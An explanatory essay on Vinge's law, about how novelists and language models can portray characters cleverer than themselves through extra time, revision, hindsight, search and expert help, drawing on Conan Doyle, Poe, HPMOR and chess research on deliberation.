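# How authors and language models exceed their unaided ability through deliberation, drafting and search

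## What does it mean to write a mind smarter than your own?

Novelists often write characters who are cleverer than they are, such as detectives, generals and inventors. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, do something similar when a user asks one to answer as a famous physicist or a master strategist. In both cases, the reader credits the words to the character rather than to the writer or model that composed them. A novelist can spend a month on a deduction that a detective makes in a second, and a language model can write pages of working, or attempt a question a hundred times, before giving the character's answer. How far can this effort raise a character above what the writer or model could manage at once? The question is partly about literature and partly about computation, and science-fiction writers were the first to encounter it.

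In 1962 Vernor Vinge, later a mathematician and novelist, was in his last year of high school and planning a story about the first man to have his mind linked directly to a computer. In the plot, scientists would try the device on a chimpanzee first. Vinge's younger sister found everything except the chimpanzee dull, so he wrote that part and put off what he called the important story, the one with a human hero. He recalls this in an introduction excerpted on Barnes & Noble's page for *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*. John W. Campbell, who edited the magazine *Analog*, bought the chimpanzee story, "Bookworm, Run!". In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) described its hero as a chimpanzee raised to human intelligence, a level that a human author already has.

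Vinge once tried to write a story about a greater-than-human intelligence. The editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vinge's Law*, an entry in the online mathematics and AI safety encyclopedia Arbital, reprints Vinge's account of the letter. Vinge came to think that every writer who imagines an intelligence greater than the human one runs into the same trouble. He wrote that Mark Twain could have predicted television but a dog never could. His 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* describes "an opaque wall across the future" that writers of technically minded science fiction had begun to feel.

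Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI-safety researcher who also writes fiction, turned the anecdote into a rule he named Vinge's law: an author cannot write a realistic character much smarter than the author. To know how such a character would think, the author would already have to be that smart. An author can still call a character a genius, because the law concerns only the thoughts shown on the page. Scholars Online's *The Sherlock Holmes Law* states more bluntly that a character cannot think anything the author is unable to think.

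### The argument from Deep Blue

The argument for Vinge's law comes from chess. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. If you could predict exactly which move Deep Blue would make in any position, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. You cannot play that well, so you cannot predict the moves. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* adds that even Deep Blue's programmers gave up the ability to intuit its moves in advance when they built a player stronger than themselves. By the same reasoning, writers cannot predict exactly what a character smarter than themselves would think.

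Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* restricts the argument to domains too complicated for perfect play, and to people predicting without a machine's help. In noughts and crosses, for example, anyone can learn the best move in every position, and even a brilliant opponent can't improve on it. Even where the argument applies, a weaker mind can know a good deal about a smarter one. In Read the Sequences' *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a passenger being driven to the airport by a friend through an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict a single turn but is sure of the destination. Similarly, an author can know that the great general will win the war but have no idea how to write the campaign.

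A second thought experiment from Arbital shows that picking moves from your predictions of a stronger player doesn't reproduce that player's skill. For every position, you write down how probable you think each of Deep Blue's possible moves is. A player named RandomBlue then picks its moves at random, using your probabilities. You expect the same thing of both players on any one turn, but you expect very different games. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you overlooked, whereas an unlikely move by RandomBlue is probably as bad as it looks. Language models also pick their words at random, using probabilities. If a model has only a vague estimate of what a genius would say next, words picked from that estimate may sound like the genius but be no better than RandomBlue's moves.

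### Equal time and equal information

Being able to predict Deep Blue's moves would let you play as well as Deep Blue only if you could make the predictions while the clock runs. A reader commenting on Arbital's entry on Vinge's principle pointed out that anyone could in theory work through Deep Blue's computations with pencil and paper and arrive at its exact moves. The reader granted that this would take an unfeasible amount of time, and concluded that the principle holds only under time constraints. According to *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011), Alan Turing wrote a chess algorithm before the first computers existed and executed it himself. So the argument establishes that a weaker player cannot predict a stronger one in the time the stronger one takes. A chess player has to work within that time limit, but a novelist does not.

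The same reasoning applies to one person at two moments. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* observes that a chess player deciding whether to think for another minute cannot know in advance exactly what those thoughts will be. If you could name the move you would prefer a minute from now, you would play it now. The extra minute makes you, in a small way, a player you cannot yet predict. Likewise, an author beginning a first draft cannot predict what they will have written by the tenth.

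*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a 1995 computer science paper, formalises this point. It starts with a perfectly rational agent, one whose behaviour achieves the highest possible value across a set of environments. No real program can do this outside trivial settings, because the next event arrives before the program has worked out the best response to the last one. The paper therefore defines the optimal program as the one that does best among those a given machine can run. On this view, ability depends on the program, the machine and the time available, so a comparison of an author with a character has to specify how much time each one has.

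The chess argument also assumes equal information, since both players see the whole board. But Kasparov complained that he had not seen Deep Blue's earlier games before the match, while the IBM team had prepared most thoroughly for the openings it expected from him. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) says the complaint may have been justified, although none of that preparation came up in play. The author of a murder mystery has a far larger advantage over the characters, because the author decides who committed the murder. The strict form of Vinge's law therefore applies only to an author who has no more time or knowledge than the character.

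### What a model can do unaided

An author's unaided ability is what they can produce at once, without revision. Defining the equivalent for a language model requires a short explanation of how one works.

A language model is a network of simple computing units arranged in layers, with connections of adjustable strength between them. *Process vs. Product*, an essay on how engineers train such networks, uses the prompt "The capital of France is", which an untrained network might continue with "toaster". Training adjusts the connections to make "Paris" more likely and everything else less likely, and repeats this trillions of times on other text. The network handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A forward pass is one run of the input through the network's fixed number of layers, which gives a probability for every possible next token. Sampling means drawing one token according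 to those probabilities. The program then adds that token to the text and runs another pass.

For a question q, the probability of a whole answer of T tokens is the product of the probabilities at each step:

P(x₁, x₂, …, x_T | q) = P(x₁ | q) × P(x₂ | q, x₁) × … × P(x_T | q, x₁, …, x_{T−1})

A direct answer is sampled in one attempt, with no reasoning before it. It is the baseline for a model's unaided ability, and it already takes many forward passes. In a network with 100 layers, the last token of a 300-token answer comes at the end of a chain of up to 30,000 layer-steps, because each sampled token feeds into the next pass. The first token has only 100 layer-steps behind it. If the answer opens with "Yes" or "No", the model produces that verdict in a single pass, and the explanation that follows can't change it.

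Yudkowsky (2023) points out in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that much of the text on the internet took people hours or days to write, but a model in training has to predict it in a fixed number of steps per token. A person can take an hour to write a rap battle, while training rewards the model for predicting it on the fly. Arthur Conan Doyle had weeks to work out what Sherlock Holmes says in a moment, but a model that answers directly has no such time to work out what it says.

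Yudkowsky concluded that the training task is harder than being a human. Several readers objected that doing a task perfectly is a different standard from doing it as well as some actual system does. His defenders read him as claiming only that training keeps rewarding improvement past the human level. That weaker claim is sound, and it is a reason not to assume that a model can't exceed the ability of the people who wrote its training text. It does not establish how much any particular network can work out in one pass.

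### Reasoning, repetition, search and hindsight

Inference-time computation is the computation a language model uses to answer a question after training has ended. The aids described below use more of it than a direct answer does, and each corresponds to something authors do.

The simplest way to exceed one's unaided ability is to reason for longer. A language model can do this by writing a chain of thought, which is intermediate text it produces before its answer. Each extra token brings another forward pass, and every later pass can use the results already written down, so a calculation too long for one pass can be spread over thousands. Authors use notes and outlines in the same way, because they can hold only a few things in mind at a time.

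A model can also attempt the same question many times. Because it samples its tokens, its answers can differ, and one of them may be right even if most are wrong. Coverage is the chance that at least one of n answers is correct. Picking out the correct answer requires a verifier, which is whatever judges the candidates. An exact verifier, such as a program that checks mathematical proofs, makes no mistakes about the property it tests. A learned verifier is a trained model and can make mistakes. Best-of-n sampling keeps the answer that the verifier scores highest. An author who writes six versions of a speech and keeps one is using their own taste as a learned verifier.

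In search, a system extends partial solutions, scores them before they are complete, discards the weak ones and uses the scores to decide what to try next. Deep Blue worked this way. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* explains that older chess engines look some number of moves ahead and then apply a formula to the positions they reach. The formula is very crude and evaluates positions much less accurately than a grandmaster does, but the engine examines far more of them. Deep Blue's enormous search made up for its poor evaluation, and it beat the best player in the world. The amount of search is not all that matters, though. Arbital's *Deep Blue* notes that modern programs play much better with much less computing power.

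Hindsight means knowing the outcome while writing what leads up to it. It changes the problem, whereas the other aids put more work into it. Yudkowsky's essay has an example, though he uses it for another purpose, of a web page that lists the product of two large primes, followed by the primes. Whoever made the list chose the primes and multiplied them, which is easy. Anyone predicting the page from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it, which Yudkowsky says is beyond any GPT for large primes. A mystery writer also takes the easier direction by picking the murderer and then laying the clues, which is one of several devices authors use against Vinge's law. The detective then appears to have worked out the murderer from the clues.

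### Seeming smart, being fast and being right

People who call a character smart often mean only that the character gives the impression of intelligence, which is a poor guide to ability. Holmes gives that impression, but according to the Scholars Online essay, he notices implausibly small details and draws conclusions very quickly, by inferences that strain logic and turn out correct because Doyle makes them so. Deep Blue did find strong moves, yet Kasparov later called it "as intelligent as your alarm clock", a remark quoted in Cardiff University's *Leave it to the Machines?* (2023). During the match, however, one move had looked so human to him that he suspected cheating.

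An author can fake speed more easily than any other part of a smarter mind, because a book takes longer to write than to read. The science-fiction writer Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months, but that superhumanly intelligent characters are still very hard to write. Vinge's 1993 essay distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running faster, from "strong superhumanity", which is something more than that. He doubted that the first could grow into the second, since a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years might never have a single human insight. Scholars Online makes the comparison with an old Z80 processor, which would still perform the same operations at a hundred times its normal speed.

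The essay's other example complicates this. As a schoolboy, the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss is said to have added the numbers from 1 to 100 in a second or two by pairing 1 + 100, 2 + 99 and so on. Each of the fifty pairs makes 101, so the total is 50 × 101 = 5,050. An author who had never heard of the trick could add up the numbers in half an hour and let a character announce 5,050 at once. The answer would be right and the speed convincing, but the author could not have the character explain the pairing unless the half hour of adding happened to suggest it. Vinge's law does not cover whether, or how often, extra time leads to such insights. That has to be measured on problems whose correct answers don't depend on the author.

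### The model and the character

Correct answers may also be out of character. A good portrayal of Aristotle will say that the Sun goes round the Earth. The character is the person portrayed in a text, as distinct from the author or model that produces it. Fidelity is how well a portrayal matches the character described, and ability is how good the character's answers and plans are. Correcting Aristotle's astronomy would raise the character's ability but lower the portrayal's fidelity. *How can LLMs be understood as “simulators”?* uses simulator theory's term for characters, "simulacra", but the distinction between the character and the author or model does not depend on that theory.

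There is some evidence inside the network that a model can play a character without adopting the character's beliefs. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character questions and answers for each of fifteen historical personas, after which it took on the assigned identity in 98.4% of tests. They also used a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the network's internal activity whether it represents a statement as true. On a scale from 0 for the average falsehood to 1 for the average truth, the false beliefs of the persona's era rose by only 0.05, so the model could imitate Darwin while its internal representation of the facts barely changed. A more intensive method of character training produced a rise of 0.124, so the gap between the model's answers and what it represents as true can narrow. The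 researchers accept that their probe may detect something close to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

A character's choices also depend heavily on the model. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) stopped forty stories partway through and had six models play the characters from there. At 3,846 decision points, they removed the character's personality and goals, kept the name, place and memories, and compared what the model did with what the character had done. In about three-quarters of cases, the model's default was already something the character would accept. The personality demonstrably changed how forcefully the character acted in fewer than one case in five. This measures boldness rather than intelligence, but it means a clever or daring act cannot simply be attributed to the description in the prompt.

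The writer can also take much longer to work out a deduction than the character does. A model may spend ten thousand forward passes on a chain of thought and discard nineteen drafts out of twenty before writing a scene in which a detective glances at the mud on a visitor's boots and, within a second, names the street he came from.

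## How do authors use time, revision and hindsight?

An author's simplest aid is time. Larry Niven's remark that an author can spend months working out what a character thinks of in seconds describes common practice. The novelist Dan Wells gives an example in *Characters Who Are Smarter Than You Are*, an episode of Writing Excuses, a podcast in which writers discuss their methods. In his book *Bluescreen*, two gangs start a gunfight, and the heroine, a gamer and hacker who can't fight, has to stop them. Wells was stuck for a couple of days. Then he remembered that everyone in the book has a computer in their head, and that he had already shown pop-up advertisements intruding on people's vision. The heroine uses the advertising system to blind the gang members, and she thinks of it in seconds.

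The podcast's hosts ask listeners to write down the first solution they think of to a character's problem, spend a week thinking and doing research, note every new solution that occurs to them, and then compare them all. The first solution is a sample of the author's unaided ability. By the end of the week, the author has several solutions to choose from and probably knows more about the subject.

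Yudkowsky works through candidates similarly. His *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) retells the Harry Potter story with a scientifically minded hero. In Gretta's interview with him, *HPMOR: The (Probably) Untold Lore*, he discusses trying to make every character impressive, even Crabbe and Goyle, the two thugs who follow Draco Malfoy. He considered making them secret masterminds who control Draco, but that would have diminished Draco. Having them control their whole school house didn't fit, and making them a stock pair of villains seemed arbitrary. Then it occurred to him that the boys had seen plays with such a pair and thought they were supposed to act that way. He judged this good enough and moved on to the next character.

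In the same interview, Yudkowsky warned that thinking the same thoughts for longer won't necessarily lead to new ones. Wells's two days helped because he came up with an idea he hadn't had on the first day. Arthur Conan Doyle found that new ideas came slowly. He recalled that each Sherlock Holmes story needed a plot as clear-cut and original as a longish book's, and that plots invented too quickly became thin or didn't hold together.

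Revision then changes how a character's thinking appears to readers. Mary Robinette Kowal, another of the podcast's hosts, often has a character reason through an early problem on the page, trying one option after another, and Wells tidies up such passages afterwards. Later in the book, Kowal works out the reasoning off the page and lets the character jump to the answer. Readers have already watched the character think, so they assume the character reasoned the same way this time. She sometimes removes steps so that the character reaches the answer just before the reader does. These cuts make the character seem quicker but don't change the quality of the answer.

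Readers also misjudge how much work an author has done. In the comments on his essay *How to Write Deep Characters*, Yudkowsky wrote that people congratulate him on the effort of keeping HPMOR's time-travel plots straight, although he does them in his head without notes and doesn't find them difficult. A commenter suggested that people think about time travel for five seconds, fail to come up with a plot, and conclude that writing one must be very hard.

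### Three ways to cheat Vinge's law

In December 2014, katydee's LessWrong post *Yudkowsky's Abridged Guide to Intelligent Characters* linked to a series of posts that Yudkowsky had just finished. Yudkowsky's guide describes three techniques that let an author partly get around Vinge's law. All three depend on the author's control over the world the character has to think in.

An author decides what a character has to work with, and can plant the means of solving a problem in earlier chapters. Wells had put in the advertisements before he knew what he would use them for, and an author without such luck can go back and add something. Planting only impresses readers if they know what is possible in the story's world, which is especially difficult in science fiction. Niven discussed this in an afterword that Kirtley (2009) reproduces in *larry niven on science fiction mysteries*. If the rules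 are strange, the reader of a locked-room murder can't exclude time travel, invisible killers or a newly invented device, so the author has to establish what cannot happen as well as what can. Niven thought a fair puzzle was possible but very difficult to write.

An author can also choose only puzzles that the character can solve, while the character appears to deal with whatever happens to come up. Conan Doyle would not write a Holmes story without a problem that interested him and a plot he thought worthy, so readers see only the cases he selected. A real detective has to take the cases that come in, including some that nobody could solve.

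Finally, an author can declare that a plan works. In life, many ideas that seem excellent fail when someone tries them, but a novelist can leave out the failure. Conan Doyle did this knowingly. When a worried editor told him that there was no second line of rails at one spot, he answered, "I make one." He knew little about horse racing when he wrote about it in "Silver Blaze", and a sporting paper explained that half the people in the story would have gone to jail and the other half would have been banned from racing.

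In "The Adventure of the Priory School", Holmes tells from a bicycle's tracks which way it was going. Many readers objected, so Conan Doyle took out his own bicycle to check. He had assumed that the way the rear wheel's track overlay the front wheel's would show the direction, but it looked the same both ways. He also noticed that on undulating ground the wheels sink deeper going uphill than down, so he decided that Holmes had been right, though for a better reason that he found only years after the story.

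Yudkowsky holds that these artifices can make a character somewhat more intelligent than the author's labour alone would, but cannot replace that labour: "you cannot get something for nothing". He blames the film industry's stock genius on writers who want to portray brilliance without doing any thinking. This is a writer's judgement, unsupported by measurements, and it applies only to intelligence that the reader can inspect. An author can report that a heroine has won a Nobel Prize without any such labour. When shown the guide, the web novelist Wildbow reportedly replied that he just does what feels natural, so authors may use the artifices without thinking of them as such.

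### Starting from the end

In *The Philosophy of Composition* (1846), Poe argued that a writer should work out every plot through to its ending before starting to write. His opening example came from a letter in which Charles Dickens told him that William Godwin wrote the novel *Caleb Williams* backwards. In their notes to the essay, Levine and Levine (2009) quote Godwin's own account of inventing the third volume first, then the second, and finally the first.

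Poe says he began his poem "The Raven" by settling on about a hundred lines, a melancholy tone and the refrain "Nevermore". He then looked for a creature that could plausibly keep repeating one word, and considered a parrot before he thought of a raven. Next he decided on the last question that the grieving lover would ask the bird, the one to which "Nevermore" would be the most painful answer. He wrote that stanza before any other so that the earlier questions could build up to it. He says he would have deliberately weakened an earlier stanza if it had turned out more vigorous than the climax.

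It is doubtful whether Poe really worked like this. Levine and Levine note that many readers take the passage in which he reasons from vowel sounds to "Nevermore" as the best evidence that the essay is at least partly a joke. Conan Doyle's description of his own method is plainer and easier to believe. When asked whether he knew the end of a Holmes story before he started, he answered that of course he did. He began with the key idea, then set about concealing it and emphasised everything that could point to a different explanation. Holmes sees what is wrong with each alternative and reaches the true solution by steps he can justify. Conan Doyle already knew what was wrong with the alternatives because he had put them there himself.

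Poe had recognized this device in his own detective stories. In an August 1846 letter, *Edgar Allan Poe to Phillip P. Cooke*, he wrote that people thought the stories "more ingenious than they are" because of their method and their air of method. He asked what was so clever about unravelling a web that the author had woven in order to unravel it. He said that readers confuse the ingenuity of Dupin, his detective, with that of the writer.

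A simple calculation illustrates how large the advantage can be. An author picks two prime numbers, 7,919 and 6,841, and multiplies them on paper in a few minutes to get 54,173,879. In the story, a stranger gives the heroine that number and she instantly names the two primes. Someone who had only the product and tried dividing it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, would find a factor on the 881st attempt. At one division a minute, that would take almost fifteen hours.

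The author can even supply the heroine's reasoning. Half the sum of the two primes is 7,380 and half their difference is 539, so she can explain that she recognised the number as a difference of two squares:

54,173,879 = 7,380² − 539² = (7,380 + 539) × (7,380 − 539) = 7,919 × 6,841

This is a real factoring method that goes back to the mathematician Pierre de Fermat. It starts at the first whole number above the target's square root, which here is 7,361, and goes up by one until the number's square minus the target is itself a square. This target takes only twenty tries because its two primes are close together. A woman who could run through those tries at a glance would be a prodigy, but her author already knew the primes and only had to add, subtract and halve.

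The trick relies on hindsight, so it works for a number of any size, but only if the author chose the factors. If a reader multiplies two primes in private and sends the author only the product, the author faces the same problem as the heroine, but without the hurry. If the product has eight digits, a patient author could factor it by hand in a few days, since it would take at most 1,229 divisions, and a computer could do it at once. If the primes were hundreds of digits long, the extra days would not help.

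A detective writer also has an advantage over someone factoring 54,173,879. Only one pair of primes gives that product, and anyone can check it, but a story's clues may fit several culprits, and there are no facts beyond the text to check the author's choice against. Readers can still sometimes show that the reasoning doesn't hold. *Introduction to Critical Essays on Sir Arthur Conan Doyle* recounts how the critic Andrew Lang took apart Holmes's explanation of which student copied the examination papers in "The Adventure of the Three Students". Lang argued that no one could believe it and demanded to know whether Holmes was hiding the truth, but Conan Doyle never replied.

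### Help from readers and experts

An author can also ask other people for ideas. Yudkowsky did this on a large scale in early 2015, near the end of HPMOR. He left Harry naked and holding only his wand, surrounded by the villain Voldemort and thirty-six armed followers. Yudkowsky then gave readers what he called a final exam. They had sixty hours to post a way for Harry to escape immediate death, or the story would get a shorter and sadder ending. No one was coming to rescue Harry, and he could use only powers the story had already shown. Harry had about a minute, so each reader had about 3,600 times as long.

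The exam's rules applied Vinge's law directly. If a reader could say exactly how to do something, Harry could think of it. An answer in which Harry persuades Voldemort was no use unless the reader could work out what Harry would say. Volunteers catalogued 1,843 of the replies. A quarter of the first 88 contained no solution, but the fourth reply already proposed using magic to make a carbon wire. In the published answer, Harry turns a sliver of his wand into a fine carbon thread, loops it round thirty-six necks and Voldemort's wrists, and pulls it tight.

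Yudkowsky had probably settled on the answer beforehand, rather than picking the best of his readers' ideas. He had scheduled the next chapter for ten hours after the deadline, and one reader in the *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion thread, March 2015* (2015) pointed to passages in chapters 7 and 10 where Harry thinks about beheading his enemies. In an earlier trial run, Yudkowsky certainly had his own solution, and he wrote in HPMOR's *Author's Notes, Ch. 81* that he was amazed to see readers collectively find almost every element of it. They missed only a payment of money and the fact that Harry frightens a monster instead of destroying it. So the readers mainly tested the puzzle. They had to solve it without the author's hindsight, and their success is good evidence that a person in Harry's place could have found the answer, given enough time.

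But Yudkowsky was the only judge, and some readers disputed the result. One objected that the story had never shown whether a wand could transform part of itself, and suggested in hindsight that a resource could have been planted earlier. Harry notices wear on his wand in chapter 91, and he could have had it varnished then, which would have given him something to transform later. Another reader doubted that anyone could steer a thread over so many heads, at a distance and in the open air, without a slip on the first attempt. Several asked why a villain as careful as Voldemort had let Harry keep the wand at all.

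Experts can supply what neither the author nor the readers could find. In the 2020 television series *The Queen's Gambit*, about an orphan who becomes a chess champion, the heroine's moves look strong because two strong players, Garry Kasparov and the chess teacher Bruce Pandolfini, advised on the games. This is consistent with the argument from Deep Blue, which concerns predicting a stronger player's moves, because the scriptwriter could ask for the moves instead of predicting them.

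Kowal has dyscalculia, a condition that makes arithmetic very hard, but Elma, the heroine of her novel *The Calculating Stars*, does astonishing calculations in her head. For most of the book, Kowal treats mathematics like a system of magic. The other characters regard Elma as the fastest calculator they know, and Kowal simply states the results. When Elma has to explain a formula to a congressional hearing, Kowal uses one from the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun. She included perhaps a sixteenth of it, which was already more than the politicians could follow. She also leaves blanks in her manuscripts for specialists to fill, and says this makes the character literally smarter than she is.

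That is true of Kowal but not of the specialists. When an author has outside help, Vinge's law applies to the whole group that produced the text. Elma can know as much as a rocket engineer and an astronaut together, which is more than any one person is likely to know, but she can't explain a formula that nobody has discovered.

### Problems the author did not choose

Poe and Conan Doyle both tried to solve mysteries that someone else had made. In May 1841, while Dickens's novel *Barnaby Rudge* was still appearing in instalments, Poe published a prediction of how it would turn out. According to Levine and Levine, he named the right murderer, got several other predictions wrong, and later boasted of his solution. This was a respectable result for a clever reader, but Poe's fictional detective Dupin does much better.

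People sent Conan Doyle real cases, and he described one success in detail. A man had withdrawn his whole bank balance of £40 and gone to a London hotel. He returned from a music hall at about ten, changed his clothes and vanished. Conan Doyle reasoned that a man who takes all his money means to disappear. The night porter would have noticed him leaving after the doors were locked, so he must have slipped out while other guests were returning from the theatre, between eleven and half past. He would not have needed the hotel if he had wanted to hide in London, so he was catching a train. He would choose a large terminus to get lost in the crowd. The expresses to Edinburgh and Glasgow left at about midnight, and the man had in fact gone to Edinburgh.

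On other occasions Conan Doyle did worse. When someone burgled the village inn near his house, the local constable caught the thief while Conan Doyle had established only that the man was left-handed and had nails in his boots. He also failed completely to explain a registered letter from Canada that contained two blank sheets of paper and was addressed to a man who had been dead for years. Because he chose which cases to tell, they don't show how often he succeeded. He acknowledged that tackling a practical problem was very different from solving one under his own conditions. He also said that strange and dramatic details are a great help to a detective, and that a case is hopeless when it offers nothing to get hold of. An author can always include such details when inventing a case.

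The devices are weakest where a character needs judgement, the ability to tell which of several sensible plans will succeed. A novelist writing about a brilliant general can decide that the night march through the marshes takes the enemy by surprise. But a reader who asks that general how to win a war that is still going on will get the novelist's own opinion, improved by whatever time and advice the novelist can find.

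## How much do people gain from more time and second attempts?

Novelists rarely leave evidence of how much their extra effort added. Nobody scored Dan Wells's first idea for stopping the gunfight against the one he found two days later, and Conan Doyle chose which of his real cases to describe. Chess is easier to study. The opponent sets the problems, and computer programs can grade every move because they play much better than any person. Players also have a common scale of ability, the Elo rating. A bright beginner rates about 1000, a good club player 1600, a master 2200 and a contender for the world championship 2800.

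### First moves and final moves

In 2012 Moxley and colleagues gave stronger chess players (average rating 2194) and weaker ones (1836) a series of tactical positions, with five minutes for each, and asked them to think aloud. The researchers recorded the first move each player mentioned and the move they finally chose, and used a program to grade both. Both groups chose better moves after deliberating, especially in difficult positions. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (Vidulich and Tsang, 2026) reports that in easy positions the stronger players kept their first move 73% of the time and the weaker ones 50%. In difficult positions the figures were 22% and 25%. Players have usually looked at the board for a few seconds before mentioning any move, so the experiment measures the gain from thinking for minutes rather than seconds.

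Chabris and Hearst (2003) compared tournament games that the same top grandmasters played at two speeds, about three minutes a move in classical chess and less than thirty seconds a move in rapid chess. They counted a move as a blunder if a chess program rated it about 1.5 pawns worse than the program's top move. The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games and 6.85 in rapid games.

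Chabris and Hearst considered this a substantial difference. In *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, Gobet thought it could equally well be called small, because players with less than a sixth of the time made only 36.5% more blunders. He holds that chess skill rests mainly on recognising familiar patterns, and argued that such a large cut in time should have done more damage if skill rested on searching ahead. He also objected that the count catches only gross mistakes, while top players may lose more games through small mistakes that accumulate. The count also depends on the program used to find blunders. In *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game*, Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic (2010) rechecked the rapid games, but not the classical ones, with a stronger program and found 7.21 blunders per 1,000 moves.

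In their own study, Vidulich and Tsang measured errors of every size by twenty grandmasters who played both a classical and a blitz tournament in the Dutch town of Wijk aan Zee in 1998 or 1999. Players averaged three minutes a move in the classical games and 7.5 seconds in blitz. The study used 104 pairs of games in which the same two players met at both speeds. On average, a move was 0.20 pawns worse than a chess program's best move in the classical games and 0.38 pawns worse in blitz. Eighteen of the twenty did worse in blitz, and the average difference was 1.3 times the standard deviation of the individual differences, which is a large effect. Even for the best players in the world, deliberation prevents about half the loss they would incur by playing almost at once.

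### Why long thinks go with bad moves

Records of single chess moves seem to contradict this. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026), in *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, analysed more than 215,000 moves by professionals and found that the longer a player thought, the less likely the move was to be the best one. In classical games, each additional minute went with a drop of about two percentage points in that likelihood. Regan (2024), in the slides *Time and Difficulty*, found the same pattern in extreme form among eight-year-olds at a world championship for children, whose average rating was 1596. When they moved within ten seconds, they played at about 2860, which is world-champion level. When they took five to ten minutes, they played at about 650, well below a bright beginner.

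The children took longer because the positions were harder for them. An obvious move, such as recapturing a queen, takes seconds, while a child who thinks for ten minutes is probably in trouble. Sunde and colleagues favour the same explanation for the professionals, although the pattern remained after they adjusted for how hard a position was for a computer. A fair test has to hold the position constant, as Moxley and colleagues did, or look at moves that players had to make quickly. Players do perform worse when the clock forces them to hurry. Regan measured players rated between 2000 and 2200 at 2175 overall, but at about 1540 when they had three minutes or less left. The 1540 estimate is based on 633 moves and has a margin of error of 280 points either way.

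Chess players also tend to think longer about positions where thinking helps more, and this tendency is stronger among better players. Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025) found this in over 12 million online games, in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*. They estimated the benefit of thinking about a position by comparing the move a program picks after a very shallow search with the one it picks after a deep search. A novelist who writes the breakfast scene quickly and spends a week on the detective's deduction divides up time in the same way.

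### Two guesses from one person

People can often improve a guess at a quantity by guessing again and averaging the two, even when they have nothing to check the guess against. In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), Vul and Pashler asked 428 people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then unexpectedly asked the same questions again, either immediately or three weeks later. Averaging the two guesses reduced the error by about 6.5% for people who answered again immediately and by about 16% for those who waited. Averaging the first guess with another person's would have reduced it much more.

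The reason is that one person's errors are correlated. Suppose that individual guesses vary around the crowd's average with variance σ², and that any two guesses by the same person have correlation ρ. The variance of the mean of n guesses by that person is then:

Var(mean) = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Averaging two people's independent guesses halves the variance, but averaging two guesses by one person removes only a tenth of it if the guesses have a correlation of 0.8. If each guess has variance σ² and one person's guesses have correlation ρ, the variance of that person's average never falls below ρσ², however many guesses they make. The average of m independent people's guesses has a variance of σ²/m, so unlimited guesses by one person reduce the variance only as much as single guesses from 1/ρ people.

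*The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) used 1.2 million guesses to measure how much people gain from guessing again. At the end of 2013, 2014 and 2015, a Dutch casino chain invited visitors to estimate how many small objects were in a large champagne glass, with €100,000 for the closest answer. About 60,000 people each year guessed more than once. The average of a person's first two guesses was more accurate than either alone, but it improved on the first guess by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. Averaging ten guesses from one person was still slightly less accurate than averaging one guess from each of two people.

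Repeated guesses helped more when people waited between them. A person's guesses had a correlation of more than 0.8 when entered at the same moment, but about 0.5 when entered several weeks apart. By the formula, unlimited guesses from one person would be equivalent to guesses from 1.25 people in the first case and two in the second. The researchers estimated the equivalent of between 1.75 and 1.99 people for the longest possible delays. However, the visitors chose when to guess again, so those who waited may have differed in other ways. An earlier preregistered replication of Vul and Pashler's experiment had also found no benefit from delay.

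Averaging one person's guesses cancels random errors but leaves that person's systematic errors. A visitor who misjudges the depth of the glass today will probably misjudge it next week. In the casino data, the variance due to these personal biases was about twice the variance due to random errors. A second person has different biases, so averaging two people's guesses cancels some of them. Averaging a whole crowd's guesses still doesn't remove the errors that everyone shares. The geometric mean is suited to numbers that people overestimate by large factors, but in 2015 the geometric mean of all 407,622 guesses was still 86% too high.

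An author can't average two endings but can write several and choose between them. As with averaging, this helps less when the versions share the same errors. Conan Doyle could have written ten versions of the scene with the bicycle tracks without discovering the mistake his readers noticed. A language model's sampled answers can share mistakes in the same way.

### Later ideas

Extra attempts can also help because people tend to think of obvious ideas first. When people list unusual uses for an everyday object, their later ideas tend to be more original than their earlier ones. Christensen, Guilford and Wilson reported this pattern, called the serial order effect, in 1957. In *Why Do Ideas Get More Creative Across Time?* (2012), Beaty and Silvia gave 133 young adults ten minutes to think of unusual uses, recorded the time of each idea, and had three raters judge how creative it was. Ratings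 rose sharply with time and levelled off slightly towards the end. The rise was smaller among people who did better on tests of reasoning. Beaty and Silvia took this as a sign that people get to original ideas by deliberately managing their search, not only by running out of common associations.

This gives limited support to the podcast hosts' advice to spend a week looking beyond the first solution, because the experiment covered only ten minutes and the raters judged whether ideas were creative, not whether they would work. The most surprising move in chess is usually a blunder, and a heroine caught in a gunfight needs a plan that is both surprising and sound.

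### Planning, feedback and revision

Linda Flower and John Hayes set out the standard account of how people write in *A Cognitive Process Theory of Writing* (1981), based on recordings of writers thinking aloud. They distinguished three processes. Planning covers finding ideas, organising them and setting goals. Translating, their word for drafting, turns the plans into sentences. Reviewing means evaluating the text and changing it. Writers can switch between these at any moment, and what they have already written becomes part of the problem they are working on. A writer may discover from a sentence halfway down the page what the piece is about, and change the plan. This is hard to reconcile with Poe's claim to have settled everything in advance.

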